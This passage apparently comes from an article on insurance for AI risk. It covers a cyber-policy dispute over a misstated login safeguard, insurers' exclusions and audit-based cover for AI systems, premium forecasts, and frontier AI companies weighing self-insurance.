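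Insurers have used such powers in the United States. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it used a second login step to protect its systems, but Travelers alleged that it did so only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An honest "no" on the application might have led to a higher premium or a refusal, but the company could then have looked for cover elsewhere.

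Insurers' requirements for AI are still patchy. Some have moved away from covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Other insurers will cover an AI system only if someone examines it first. Armilla assesses models before insuring them, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. These insurers have a reason to prefer an accurate but weak result to a good but vague one, because they have to set a price and may have to pay claims.

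Deloitte has forecast that AI insurance could bring in about $4.7 billion a year in premiums by 2032. Even if it does, insurers may have more influence over small suppliers than over frontier companies, since a company that insures itself doesn't have to fill in an insurer's application form. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims, because insurers were reluctant to cover them.
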